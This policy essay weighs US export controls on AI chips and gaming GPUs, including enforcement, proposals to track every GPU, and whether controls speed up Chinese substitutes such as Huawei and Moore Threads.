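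The Bureau of Industry and Security also wants other governments to help with enforcement. It says the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule and may respond with import restrictions or new license requirements. A government could reasonably inspect a few dozen data centers to avoid those penalties, but it would have much more trouble preventing people from carrying gaming cards across a border.

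### Regulating every GPU or none

The broadest proposal comes from people who think advanced AI could kill everyone. In an essay in *Time*, Yudkowsky tells governments to "track all GPUs sold" and to shut down large clusters and training runs. He wants an international agreement that covers governments and militaries as well as companies. If a single violation could be catastrophic, even a small amount of unregistered hardware matters, and the inconvenience to gamers is trivial by comparison.

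That conclusion depends on how likely the catastrophe is and whether gaming cards could contribute to it. Tracking every sale makes the most sense if someone could train a dangerous model undetected on scattered gaming cards, but nobody has shown that this is possible for models near the frontier. If only very large projects pose the danger, tracking large orders and large data centers would provide most of the benefit.

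Members of Congress who want stricter controls have mostly focused on data center chips. After the committee released the license records, Representative Gregory Meeks, its leading Democrat, said BIS had "failed to enforce the rules". He was referring to chips that already needed a license. Extending controls to gaming cards would not address his criticism and could make enforcement harder by giving BIS more to review.

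At the other extreme, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the American export controls "a failure" in May 2025. Nvidia also lobbied against the November 2026 rule, arguing that it would backfire on the United States, according to a Gizmodo report cited by The Tech Portal. The company would gain revenue if the controls ended, which is a reason to check its claims but doesn't make them wrong.

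President Trump has taken a position between these positions. On the day the Commerce Department issued the November rule, he defended the sale of chips below the most advanced level, saying, "Selling the other chips is a good thing, not a bad thing," as quoted in CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. That view supports exempting most gaming cards, but it doesn't settle whether to exempt the RTX 5090.

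### Whether controls speed up foreign substitutes

Huang mainly argued that controls help Nvidia's Chinese competitors. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent in about four years. In his view, the controls gave Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support to accelerate their development". This is plausible, because a customer who can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from someone else, and the new supplier can use the income to improve its chips.

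The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accepted part of this argument in 2023, when it wrote that its controls might give Chinese suppliers an opportunity to fill gaps in the market. Moore Threads, the Chinese GPU company that BIS blacklisted that year, raised about 8 billion yuan when it listed in Shanghai in December 2025, and its share price rose more than fivefold on the first day. This demand for its shares shows how much investors also hope for a Chinese alternative to Nvidia, but it isn't evidence that the company's chips are good.

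The Semiconductor Industry Association predicted that the Diffusion Rule would push customers in other countries toward Chinese suppliers. It cited two newspaper reports. The first, about a Huawei data center in Egypt, appeared in May 2024, eight months before BIS published the rule. The second, about new AI models from Alibaba's cloud business, appeared less than a week after the rule was published, long before exporters had to comply. The reports show that Chinese companies were already competing abroad, but not that the rule helped them.

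Demand for American chips is evidence that China has not quickly replaced them with its own. The applications for 3.4 million chips for China came more than three years after the first controls. Companies may have asked for more than they needed, but they would be unlikely to have applied if Huawei could supply equally good chips in the same quantities. Some opponents of the controls conceded in 2022 that substitution would be difficult. One told BIS that China could probably make the advanced chips it needed, but more slowly and at significant cost, which would be a success for a government that aims to delay China.

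Controls on chip making also limit how quickly substitutes can appear. American restrictions on chips increase demand for Huawei's products, while restrictions on manufacturing equipment and foundries make those products harder to produce. Moore Threads gained a more protected home market but lost access to foreign foundries. Removing only the manufacturing controls would therefore probably help Chinese chip makers more than any change to the rules on gaming cards.

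Beijing also promotes substitutes for its own reasons. It set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first American AI chip controls, and has since reportedly blocked a gaming card that Washington allowed. Nvidia's falling market share therefore results from American controls, Chinese policy and better Chinese products together. Huang's figures do not separate these causes, and lifting the American controls might not restore the lost sales.

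The argument is more persuasive against a broad rule that covers gaming cards. Three American companies, Nvidia, AMD and Intel, design nearly all the graphics processors that gamers buy. If the United States applied the full set of TPP and density thresholds to every chip, exporters would need a license to sell Chinese gamers an RTX 5080 or even an RTX 5070. The rule would then give Chinese makers millions of customers who had preferred Nvidia, while restricting cards that are used mostly for games.

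To help decide whether foreign products have made a control pointless, the Bureau of Industry and Security asks companies to submit data on comparable products from other countries (PolicyRisk, 2026). Companies don't have to respond, and exporters who want a control removed have the most reason to do so. The agency would get more reliable evidence by testing Chinese gaming cards itself and checking how many their makers can produce.
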